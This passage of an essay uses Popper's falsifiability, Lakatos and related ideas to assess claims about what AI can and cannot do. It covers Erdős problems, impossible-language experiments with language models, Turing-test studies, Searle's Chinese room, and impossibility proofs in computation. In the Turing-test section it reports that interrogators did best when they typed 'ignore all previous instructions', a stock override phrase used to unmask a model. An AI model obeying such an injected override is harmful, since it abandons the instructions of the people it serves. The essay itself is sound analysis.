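So far the success has not been in doubt, but often it is. Popper dealt with this in section 22 of his book, where he distinguished between a theory being falsifiable and being falsified. He argued that scientists need more than a few stray reports before they treat a theory as falsified. They need a "falsifying hypothesis", a modest statement that describes a reproducible effect and has itself survived testing. To refute "all ravens are black", it would be enough to establish that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo.

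The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often somebody must reproduce the effect. Popper answered, "in some cases not even once". He cared that other people could check the claim. For example, a visitor who goes to the zoo to see the white ravens may learn that they have died, but can still question witnesses and read documents.

For AI, a falsifying hypothesis might be that a named system, with stated settings, passes a certain test. Others can rerun the test or, if the company has withdrawn the system, examine the logs and output. The system doesn't have to pass reliably, as long as others can check that it passed. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once may be unable to repeat it, but a good photograph of the dart would refute the claim "this player never hits the bullseye".

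A genuine success can also fail to refute the claim, because no test checks a claim by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all our beliefs in 1951. Predicting anything from a hypothesis H also requires side assumptions A. If H and A together predict a result that does not occur, it follows only that H or A is false.

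Suppose the claim is that no machine can do X. It follows that no machine will pass a test of X if we also assume that the test measures X, that the machine had not seen the answers, that nobody helped it, and that the scoring was right. When a machine passes, a sceptic can keep the claim by rejecting one of these assumptions.

Popper conceded that a theory can always be rescued from a contrary result, for example by adding an assumption, changing a definition or calling the experimenter a liar. He proposed accepting a rescuing assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. The objection that a machine had memorised the answers meets this rule, because anyone can test the machine on new questions. The objection that it only seemed to understand does not, unless the person making it says what a machine with real understanding would have done differently. Sceptics can also redefine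 the task after a machine has done it.

### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The ten solutions seemed to be counterexamples to the claim that AI could not solve an open problem in mathematics.

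Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already published the answers.

The solutions were correct, and GPT-5 had found them, but the side assumption that a problem marked "open" is one that nobody has solved was false. Finding a forgotten paper that may describe the problem in quite different terms is useful and can be hard, but the claim GPT-5 seemed to refute was about a different task. The correction didn't support the impossibility claim either, because it only removed a supposed refutation.

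In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system solved Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous. Nobody had found it in the literature, although there were similar results by similar methods. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and a day later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. AI can therefore solve open problems, regardless of how the ten from 2025 are judged.

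### Languages that people could not learn

It took a few days to sort out what GPT-5 had done. Researchers have argued about language models and grammar for years, although the two sides mostly accept each other's measurements.

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that people are born with a "universal grammar" that limits which languages a child can learn. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, a model's success with English would reveal little about how people learn English. Their claim is that models cannot distinguish the two kinds of language so, unusually for an impossibility claim, a model would refute it by having more trouble with an impossible language than with a real one.

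Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, noticed that Chomsky and others who made the claim had cited only one experiment. In that study, from 2020, Mitchell and Bowers had trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on unnatural versions of English. Kallini and colleagues set up a larger test with GPT-2 small, a transformer, which is the type of network behind ChatGPT. They altered a body of English text in three ways:

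- They shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule.
- They reversed all or part of each sentence.
- They removed the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural and put a marker four words (or four tokens) further on, so that the grammar depended on counting.

They trained models from scratch on each language, five times per language, and compared them with models trained on English or something close to it. Their main measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffling according to a rule that depended on sentence length. Shuffling within groups of three tokens gave a perplexity much closer to that of English. Reversal made less difference, and the counting rules made hardly any. On a finer measure, the models predicted the markers better in their natural place,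 but they also learned to predict them four words later.

The result holds up when other people repeat it. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) reran the English experiment with less text and got the same ranking of languages. They then extended it to twelve languages from four families. In eleven of them, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its impossible variants throughout training. In Italian, swapping every two neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. The separation did not hold across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three.

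Taken literally, then, "with equal facility" is false of GPT-2 small. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, hardly contest this, but they think it proves nothing of interest. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, and shuffling by sentence length requires a model to learn a separate random order for every length, which is harder for any learner. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on others. By that argument, no learner finds all languages equally easy, so no experiment was needed to show that the literal claim is false.

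Bowers and Mitchell focus on the impossible languages that models learn almost as well as English, such as those with partly reversed sentences. They count each one as a refutation of the opposing claim, that language models are an adequate model of human learning. Both sides' claims are universal, so the same experiments can refute both. A single impossible language that gives models trouble refutes the claim that they find possible and impossible languages equally easy, and a single one that gives them no trouble refutes the claim that they are limited in the way people are. The experiments are consistent with a middle position like that of Yang and colleagues, who conclude that models have some human-like biases, but weaker ones than people have.

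Even that depends on side assumptions, which most of the later papers are about. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports an objection by Hunter to the counting experiment. The marker was right next to the verb in the natural version but four words away in the impossible one, so the models may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer comparison would use a natural rule that also links words some way apart.

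Leivada and colleagues also question the use of probabilities to measure grammar. They gave eight trained models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending. If low probability were specifically a sign of bad grammar, the models should have given "water cold" the lowest probability. Instead, all eight gave a lower probability to "cold laptops", which is grammatical but nonsensical. Seven showed no significant difference between "water cold" and the merely odd "cold tears", and the eighth gave the odd sentences lower probabilities. This is evidence against judging grammar from a single probability. It is less directly relevant to whether a model learns one whole language faster than another, which the training experiments measured.

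*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares the differences among real languages with the differences between each language and its impossible variants, rather than just comparing English with altered English. It concludes that, if perplexity is a good guide to ease of learning, models lack the human biases. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) instead proposes searching for model designs that separate the two kinds of language better than today's do.

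The answer may also depend on the type of network. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 small and an older recurrent design, the LSTM, on natural English, on reversed sentences, and on sentences where the position of the negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 did worst on the reversed sentences. The odd-or-even rule worsened its results on a small set of simple sentences but made almost no difference on a larger body of text. The LSTMs did about equally well on everything. If that holds up, "language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones" could be roughly true of the networks that Mitchell and Bowers tested in 2020 and false of the kind behind ChatGPT. But Wang and Ma trained each model only once per language and say they cannot draw statistical conclusions, so for now their result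 is closer to one of Popper's stray reports than to a reproducible effect.

### What a machine-checked proof removes

Much of this uncertainty disappears when the task is to prove a theorem in a language such as Lean. The author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A sign error that matters to the argument makes the check fail.

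The questions about luck and ability then matter much less. A proof that a system found on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one it found on its first, so nobody needs to know k or p. Nobody has to decide whether the system was "trying" or trust the company that ran it. Anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the check, even after the system is gone, so the result meets Popper's requirement of reproducibility.

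Some side assumptions remain, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Erdős had left two versions of problem 124, and in November 2025 Aristotle proved the easier one. Lean accepted the proof, but the harder version remained open at the time. Someone still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it is the one mathematicians cared about.

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it doesn't record how much of the proof came from a machine and how much from the people working with it. It also can't show whether somebody published the same theorem fifty years ago, so it would not have prevented the mistake about the ten Erdős problems. And it needs a precise statement to check. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, as Kallini and colleagues point out, so that dispute doesn't yet contain a statement Lean could check.

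## Falsifiability, "not yet" and "that is not really it"

By Popper's criterion, sceptics who say that no machine will ever do X are making a scientific claim, and optimists who answer every failure with "not yet" are not. At least one critic has used this argument against the whole field of AI.

### The complaint that belief in AI is unscientific

In Mind Matters' *Current Artificial Intelligence Research Is Unscientific*, the engineer Eric Holloway argues that much AI research assumes that the human mind can be reduced to a computer program, and that nobody has tested this assumption. The Turing test doesn't test it, because it checks only whether a machine can pass for a person. Holloway concludes that "the research itself cannot be said to be scientific". In *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, also in Mind Matters, he describes the "not yet" reply that having no algorithm for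 human intelligence today "does not mean we won't discover one tomorrow".

Holloway is right that no failure can refute the bare claim that some program can match the human mind. But the conclusion about research doesn't follow, because hardly any experiment in AI tests that claim. A team that trains a translation program and counts its errors is testing a claim about that program, and the result can refute it. Similarly, searching one planet's atmosphere for oxygen is ordinary science, even though nobody can refute the claim that there is life somewhere else.

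The proposal that launched the field in 1955 did make a sweeping claim. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes its conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". If S(m, f) stands for "machine m simulates feature f", the conjecture is:

∀f ∃m S(m, f)

This claim mixes the two quantifiers, so a single observation can neither confirm nor refute it. If one machine simulates memory, other features may still be impossible to simulate, and if it fails, another machine may succeed. The proposal called the claim a conjecture on which to proceed, which seems right. Rapaport notes that researchers have shown that many aspects of cognition are computable, and that no generally accepted argument shows that any essential aspect is not. He concludes that there is no scientific reason to believe that AI cannot succeed, though that is not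 yet a reason to believe that it will.

Holloway suggests a way to refute the optimists. Mathematicians have proved that algorithms have limits, so if people could do something beyond those limits, the mind would not be an algorithm. The reasoning is sound. Popper noted that a universal statement can contradict an existence claim such as "there are white ravens", and a proven limit on all algorithms is a universal statement.

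Holloway's example is a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. When Holloway wrote, people solved about 85% of them and the best program about 30%, which Holloway thought strongly suggested that the mind is not an algorithm. The example doesn't support that conclusion, because for any finite set of puzzles, some program prints the right answers, and 30% was only the record so far. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model used a great deal of computing to score 87.5% on a hidden set of these puzzles, which showed that "not yet" had been the correct reply to Holloway.

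### How to make "some machine will" testable

Popper's hafnium example shows how an existence claim can become testable. Chemists had been looking for hafnium, element 72, among the rare earths. Bohr's theory implied that it would resemble zirconium instead, and in 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy announced that they had found it in zirconium ore. If it had turned out to be a rare earth, that would have counted against Bohr's theory. In a later footnote, Popper stressed that an existence claim is irrefutable only when it is *isolated*. Combined with other statements, it can add to what a theory rules out.

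For AI, the simplest addition is a date. "Some machine will do X by date d" has the form:

∃m ∃t ≤ d D(m, t)

The denial of a dated forecast is a bounded impossibility claim, which good records can confirm when the date arrives. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By the end of 1967 that forecast was false. The undated claim that a computer would someday be champion was still open, and IBM's Deep Blue confirmed it in 1997 by beating the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

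We learn very little from a missed date alone, though, because the forecaster can usually keep every belief behind the forecast and blame the timing. Bohr could not have done that so easily, because his prediction came from the theory. Turing's best-known forecast falls between these two cases. In 1950 he wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. He specified a date, a kind of machine and a measure of success. No computer had done this by 2000, so the forecast failed, and it turned out to be wrong about storage as well as the date. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model that later did well in the game, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up more than 6,000 times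 the storage Turing specified.

Scaling trends come closer to the hafnium case. Researchers train a series of small models and measure each one's loss, roughly how badly it predicts the next token. They then fit a curve that relates the loss L to the amount of computing C used in training:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, so more computing lowers the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI described fitting such a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction, whereas a clear miss would have refuted the curve.

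But the curve predicts only loss, and knowing that a model will have a loss of 1.2 is not enough to know whether it will be able to diagnose patients. To predict that, a forecaster needs a second rule that links loss to the task, which experiments may also refute. OpenAI did predict how often GPT-4 would solve some of the problems in a programming test, but it reported that other abilities were harder to predict. Someone who says only that enough scaling will eventually produce human-level AI relies on the curve's credibility without making a prediction that experiments could refute, because "enough" can always mean more than anyone has tried.

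### Dreyfus on stalled research and first steps

An optimistic claim that nobody can refute may still be a poor bet. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades arguing this about symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He thought people rely on skills, bodily experience and a sense of what matters, which nobody could write down as rules. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his best-known book, he called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme.

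The term comes from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wanted to judge whole lines of research rather than single theories. For Lakatos, a research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of others that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures after the event.

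Lakatos's idea of a degenerating research program is a rather good way to judge an unfalsifiable claim. The hard core of symbolic AI was the claim that some set of explicit rules would reproduce human intelligence. No failed computer program could refute that, but observers could still ask whether the methods kept working on new problems. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered questions and obeyed commands in English about a simulated table of toy blocks. Researchers hoped to extend such programs to everyday life, which requires vastly more knowledge, but made little progress. Dreyfus used Lakatos's term a bit loosely for this pattern of early success, expansion and stagnation.

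Judging that a research programme is degenerating can justify moving money and people elsewhere, but it cannot show that the programme's hard core is false. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, as neural network research did. Interest in neural networks fell sharply after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks. Anyone judging by the record in 1975 would probably have advised against the approach behind today's language models.

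Dreyfus also borrowed an argument from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel objected to inferring eventual full success from a first success, a mistake that became known as the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Holloway quotes, similarly joked that building chatbots that fool naive judges would no more lead to AI than bouncing on a pogo stick would lead to the aeroplane.

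The fallacy is the optimist's counterpart of inferring "never" from a series of failures. Both generalize from a few cases, and neither is valid. How strongly a first step suggests that the last is possible depends on whether the remaining steps are similar to it. We know that the steps in climbing a tree are not, because trees end. A critic of AI therefore has to say what will stop progress, as Dreyfus did by pointing to common sense and the body. Even then, the argument shows that the optimist's reasoning is bad, but the conclusion may still be true.

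Bar-Hillel also named a specific limit, and he was wrong about it. In 1960 he discussed a story in which a child finds a lost toy box and "the box was in the pen". He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out that "pen" meant a playpen here. A reader can work it out from knowing how big boxes and pens are, but Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a computer with so much general knowledge. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, having learned that kind of knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

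Dreyfus's verdict on symbolic AI has held up well. The field's recent successes came mostly from systems that learn instead of following hand-written rules, as one would expect if he was right about rules. This supports his claim about symbolic programs but doesn't confirm it, because somebody may still write one that succeeds. Claims about what *computers* can't do are broader, because they also cover neural networks, which run on computers. Dreyfus was more hopeful about networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs. Language models have neither and still hold ordinary conversations, which counts against at least part of that doubt.

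By Lakatos's standard, research on these models is clearly progressive so far, because it keeps extending to new tasks and some of its predictions have come true. Successes that include solving open problems in mathematics are hard to describe as a first step. But the evidence does not show that the same methods will do everything a person can do.

### Redefining the task after a success

Just as optimists can dismiss failures by saying "not yet", sceptics can dismiss successes by saying "that is not really it". In her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

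The pattern continues. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reports that questions about how closely machines resembled people "shifted smoothly" after machines reached human level in games, image generation and protein folding.

Taken as a definition, Tesler's line makes "no machine is intelligent" true whatever happens, because the claim then means only that machines have not done what they have not done. Popper discusses this manoeuvre in physics in *Falsifiability*, the chapter of his book that contains sections 19 and 20. He conceded that someone who treats a theory as a set of definitions is consistent and unlikely to be caught in a contradiction, but objected that they stop learning. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

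Popper allowed people to change a definition if the change is useful, but the result is a new theory, which they must test from the beginning. For words whose meaning rests on usage, he forbade "surreptitious alterations". A sceptic may therefore say, "I was wrong about X, and now I claim that no machine will do Z," but may not say that X meant Z all along if it didn't.

Popper's rules also apply to optimists. He wrote that scientists can disregard a bare appeal to derivations that somebody will discover in the future. He was thinking of Hugo Dingler, who believed that physicists would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. A bare "not yet" is a similar promise. It doesn't support the possibility claim, though it is a good reason not to call that claim refuted.

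Some redefinition is honest learning. Suppose someone holds the first two of these statements and then observes the third:

1. No machine is intelligent.
2. Anything that plays champion chess is intelligent.
3. This machine plays champion chess.

Three statements cannot all be true: champion chess takes intelligence, Deep Blue played champion chess, and Deep Blue was not intelligent. After Deep Blue, most people gave up the first statement, with good reason, since the machine could do nothing but play chess. Optimists about AI had believed that statement too. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort.

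"No machine will play champion chess" is still refuted even if someone decides that chess doesn't take intelligence. That person also can no longer cite the decades of bad chess programs as evidence that machines lacked intelligence.

One can tell a rescue from a fair correction by asking whether the speaker stated or plainly implied the condition before the success. "Open problem" plainly implies that nobody has published a solution, so Bloom's objection about the ten Erdős problems was a fair correction. A condition that nobody mentioned until a machine had met all the others is probably a rescue. It may still be a good condition, in which case it belongs in a new claim.

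### The Turing test, before and after

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen circulated the best-known results on the Turing test in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes two experiments with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. Some models received only a minimal instruction to seem human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

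The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| System | All games | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

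Jones and Bergen preregistered the criterion that a machine passes if interrogators do not pick out the human significantly more often than chance. Both models passed with the persona. This criterion is slightly soft on its own, since a small enough experiment would find no significant difference for almost any machine. But ELIZA clearly failed, which shows that the interrogators could spot a weak machine, and GPT-4.5 also met a harder standard by scoring significantly above 50% in both groups.

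The results are even stronger when measured against Turing's 1950 forecast, which allowed interrogators to be right up to 70% of the time. The study's interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Without the persona, they were right 64% of the time overall, though the undergraduates were right 72% of the time.

Many people had said that no machine would pass, and some objections to the result would save their claim. One is that five minutes is too short. Turing named five minutes himself, so this objection can't save a claim about the test he described. Kapor can still make it, because the rules of his bet have required two-hour interviews since 2002. Jones and Bergen also ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which had been withdrawn, and GPT-5 too reached a pass rate of at least 50%.

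Another objection is that the judges should have been experts. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and thinks language models have convinced the public but not, in general, the judges who probe. The experiments partly support this, since interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But Turing asked for an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he spoke of a jury "who should not be expert about machines". Rapaport suggests that such a jury could still know a good deal about intelligence, so what Turing implied is debatable. An expert panel would be a sensible new test, and a sceptic who wants one should say now what result would count as a pass.

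Critics can also point out that people wrote the persona and that the models did much worse without it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Turing's question was whether a computer could play the game "with an appropriate programme", which allows human help. Still, Popper welcomed this kind of objection because it leads to a new prediction. If the models succeeded only because a person wrote the persona, a model that writes its own instructions should fail.

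Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried something close to this in Finland. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to suggest a prompt, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The model passed, and the researchers reported no support for their hypothesis. With so few judges, the result is also consistent with judges being able to choose correctly about two times in three, so it's weaker evidence than the American experiments.

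Sixteen of the Finnish judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, as if a machine could not write it. They relied on this in 23 judgments, of which 2 were correct, 15 wrong and 6 undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen mention that other versions of the test have produced different results. Failures in those versions don't make it true that no machine can pass, but they matter a great deal for judging how reliably machines pass.

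The most common reaction is to accept that the models passed but question the test itself. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) suggests that the test's historical role as a measure of intelligence is ending, and The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models won partly by making mistakes as a person would, and he believes Turing had a different kind of intelligence in mind.

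Whether this is a rescue depends on who says it. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test without intelligence, by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored list of sensible conversations. Anyone who agreed with him then can say the same today without changing their position. But people who used to cite chatbots' failures as proof that machines can't think, and who discovered the test's flaws in 2025, have dropped the link between passing and thinking. They may be right to drop it, but then they can no longer use those failures as evidence.

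### Claims that no behaviour could refute

John Searle's objection also predates the machines that passed, but unlike the others it assumes the machine performs perfectly. In 1980 Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

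Critics usually reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. They disagree about whether following rules for symbols could ever give them meaning, and better answers from the room would not help to settle that. Searle accepted that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He denied only that a program alone is enough.

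Popper would have classed Searle's claim as non-empirical, but that does not make it meaningless. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, mocked philosophers who dismiss awkward problems by choosing a "conveniently narrow meaning for 'meaning'". Critics can challenge Searle's claim by finding a faulty premise in his argument. Segersven and Henttonen object that talk of "surface mimicry" underrates how much competence a fluent conversation requires. This is a fair point, but Searle had already assumed full competence.

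Such claims therefore do not belong in a tally of predictions about performance. Counting Searle's as one that has held would give sceptics credit for a prediction that no performance could have refuted. It would also be a misreading to count his claim as failed because chatbots now talk well. The further claim that a program without understanding will never translate a novel well is a prediction, and it can be scored.

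When the wording of a claim leaves unclear whether a machine's behavior could refute it, one can ask the speaker what a machine would have to do to change their mind. In his 1949 lecture, Jefferson required a machine to feel grief and not merely signal it artificially, so a machine that wept and wrote elegies would not have refuted him.

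## Impossibility claims that a proof can settle

Mathematicians have proved that nobody will ever write a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. The proof confirms an open-ended impossibility claim. The argument that such claims can be refuted but never confirmed assumed that observation is the only evidence, so its conclusion is false for claims that can be proved.

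### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. The proof that no program can do this in every case goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936.

Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". Anyone who has H can then write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

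1. It uses H to find out whether P stops when P's input is P's own text.
2. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.

D can be run on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "runs for ever", and if D runs for ever, H must have output "stops". H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such program exists.

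Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The argument uses a table with every program down the side and every program's text along the top. On the diagonal, each program is given its own text. D does the opposite of what each program does there, so D can't be any of the programs in the table.

The proof covers every program without anyone having to check each one, so replying that nobody has found the right program yet doesn't refute it. If somebody announces a better H next year, anyone can use it to write a new D on which that H fails.

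H's task is very demanding, though, because it has to be right about *every* program and may not answer "don't know". Plenty of software can prove that particular programs stop, and a program with no loops or self-calls obviously does. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory has only finitely many states, so a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state, and a much bigger computer could in principle detect this. That doesn't help in practice, because the number of possible states of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 41 billion digits.

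### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026 a proof settled a claim of this kind that had been open since the late 1960s, about how fast anyone can multiply two matrices, or square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method finds each entry of the product of two n × n matrices by multiplying the n numbers in a row by the matching numbers in a column and adding the results. The product has n² entries, so this takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on a large matrix if you split it into a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices, then split those in the same way. Each time n doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the method takes about n^2.81 operations, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

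The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the limit of such improvements:

ω = the greatest lower bound of all τ for which some method needs at most a constant times n^τ operations

Any method has to produce n² entries, so ω is at least 2. Strassen's method confirms the possibility claim that ω is at most 2.81. The claim that ω is at least 2.25 is an impossibility claim, because it is about every possible method.

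*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, lists the record bounds on ω. The best known bound fell by only about 0.005 in thirty-six years, from about 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026. By October, OpenAI's models had lowered it to 2.25 with a new method, a drop about twenty-five times as large in two months. Anyone who had taken the earlier slow progress as a sign that the limit was near would have wrongly put ω at about 2.37.

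Mathematicians had also proved limits on particular methods. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a wide class of variants of the leading approach could never get below 2.3078. Their theorem still holds, but the new method is not in that class. When the new method appeared, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended its bound of 9/4 to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The paper also proved that no combination of the method's own ingredients could do better, but left open whether other ingredients could.

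On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Like the halting proof, it starts by assuming that the thing it rules out exists, in this case a method that beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use that method to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, built to test whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and the repeated compression would take them below it. So no method beats 9/4, and since there is a method that reaches it, ω is exactly 9/4.

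Many researchers had expected the exponent ω to be 2. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," and added that scientific thinking and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart on this question. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for or against it. He was even more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, because he had not expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

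Gasarch had not considered the possibility at all. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he writes that if 2.25 had stood for a while, perhaps 35 days at the current pace, he would have begun to think it might be optimal. He compares this with the ancient problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. For a long time people felt sure it was impossible, but they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837.

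### What the theorem about matrices covers

The theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. For n of 2 or more, a circuit that exactly computes the product of any two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. OpenAI's Lean version leaves out division and the exact constant, and proves that ω is 9/4 over every field. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt that proof from the published files, and two different checking programs accepted it.

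The theorem leaves a lot of room for faster software. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 2.8 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method uses a billion. Real computers also work on bits, so a program could in principle use the individual digits of the numbers instead of only doing arithmetic with them. Nobody has proved the bound for circuits that work on bits, according to Computational Complexity. Gasarch thinks the safe bet is that it holds for them too and that a proof will take a long time, then adds, "Just wait 35 days." Special matrices can also be much easier to multiply. If all the entries off the diagonal are zero, n multiplications are enough.

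Within its model, however, the theorem confirms an open-ended impossibility claim about AI. No AI will ever find an arithmetic circuit for multiplying n × n matrices that uses only about n^2.2 operations, however large n is. No record of failures could have confirmed this. Other mathematicians are already using the exact exponent as a premise. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) uses it to disprove a plausible rule about how the complexity of a combined computation depends on the complexity of its parts.

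Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved another impossibility claim the day before, Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Circuits whose size grows only as a fixed power of n can compute the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no such circuits can compute the permanent. The new proofs don't cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, but they show that he was right over all others. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but only slowly. The smallest known circuits have a size of about 2^n. The proofs therefore rule out circuits of polynomial size, but whether there are circuits much smaller than 2^n remains open.

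### From a theorem to "AI cannot do X"

A theorem of this kind concerns a defined class of machines and an exactly stated task. To reach a conclusion about AI, one has to add two premises:

1. No machine in class C can do task T.
2. Every AI system belongs to C.
3. Any system that can do X can do T.
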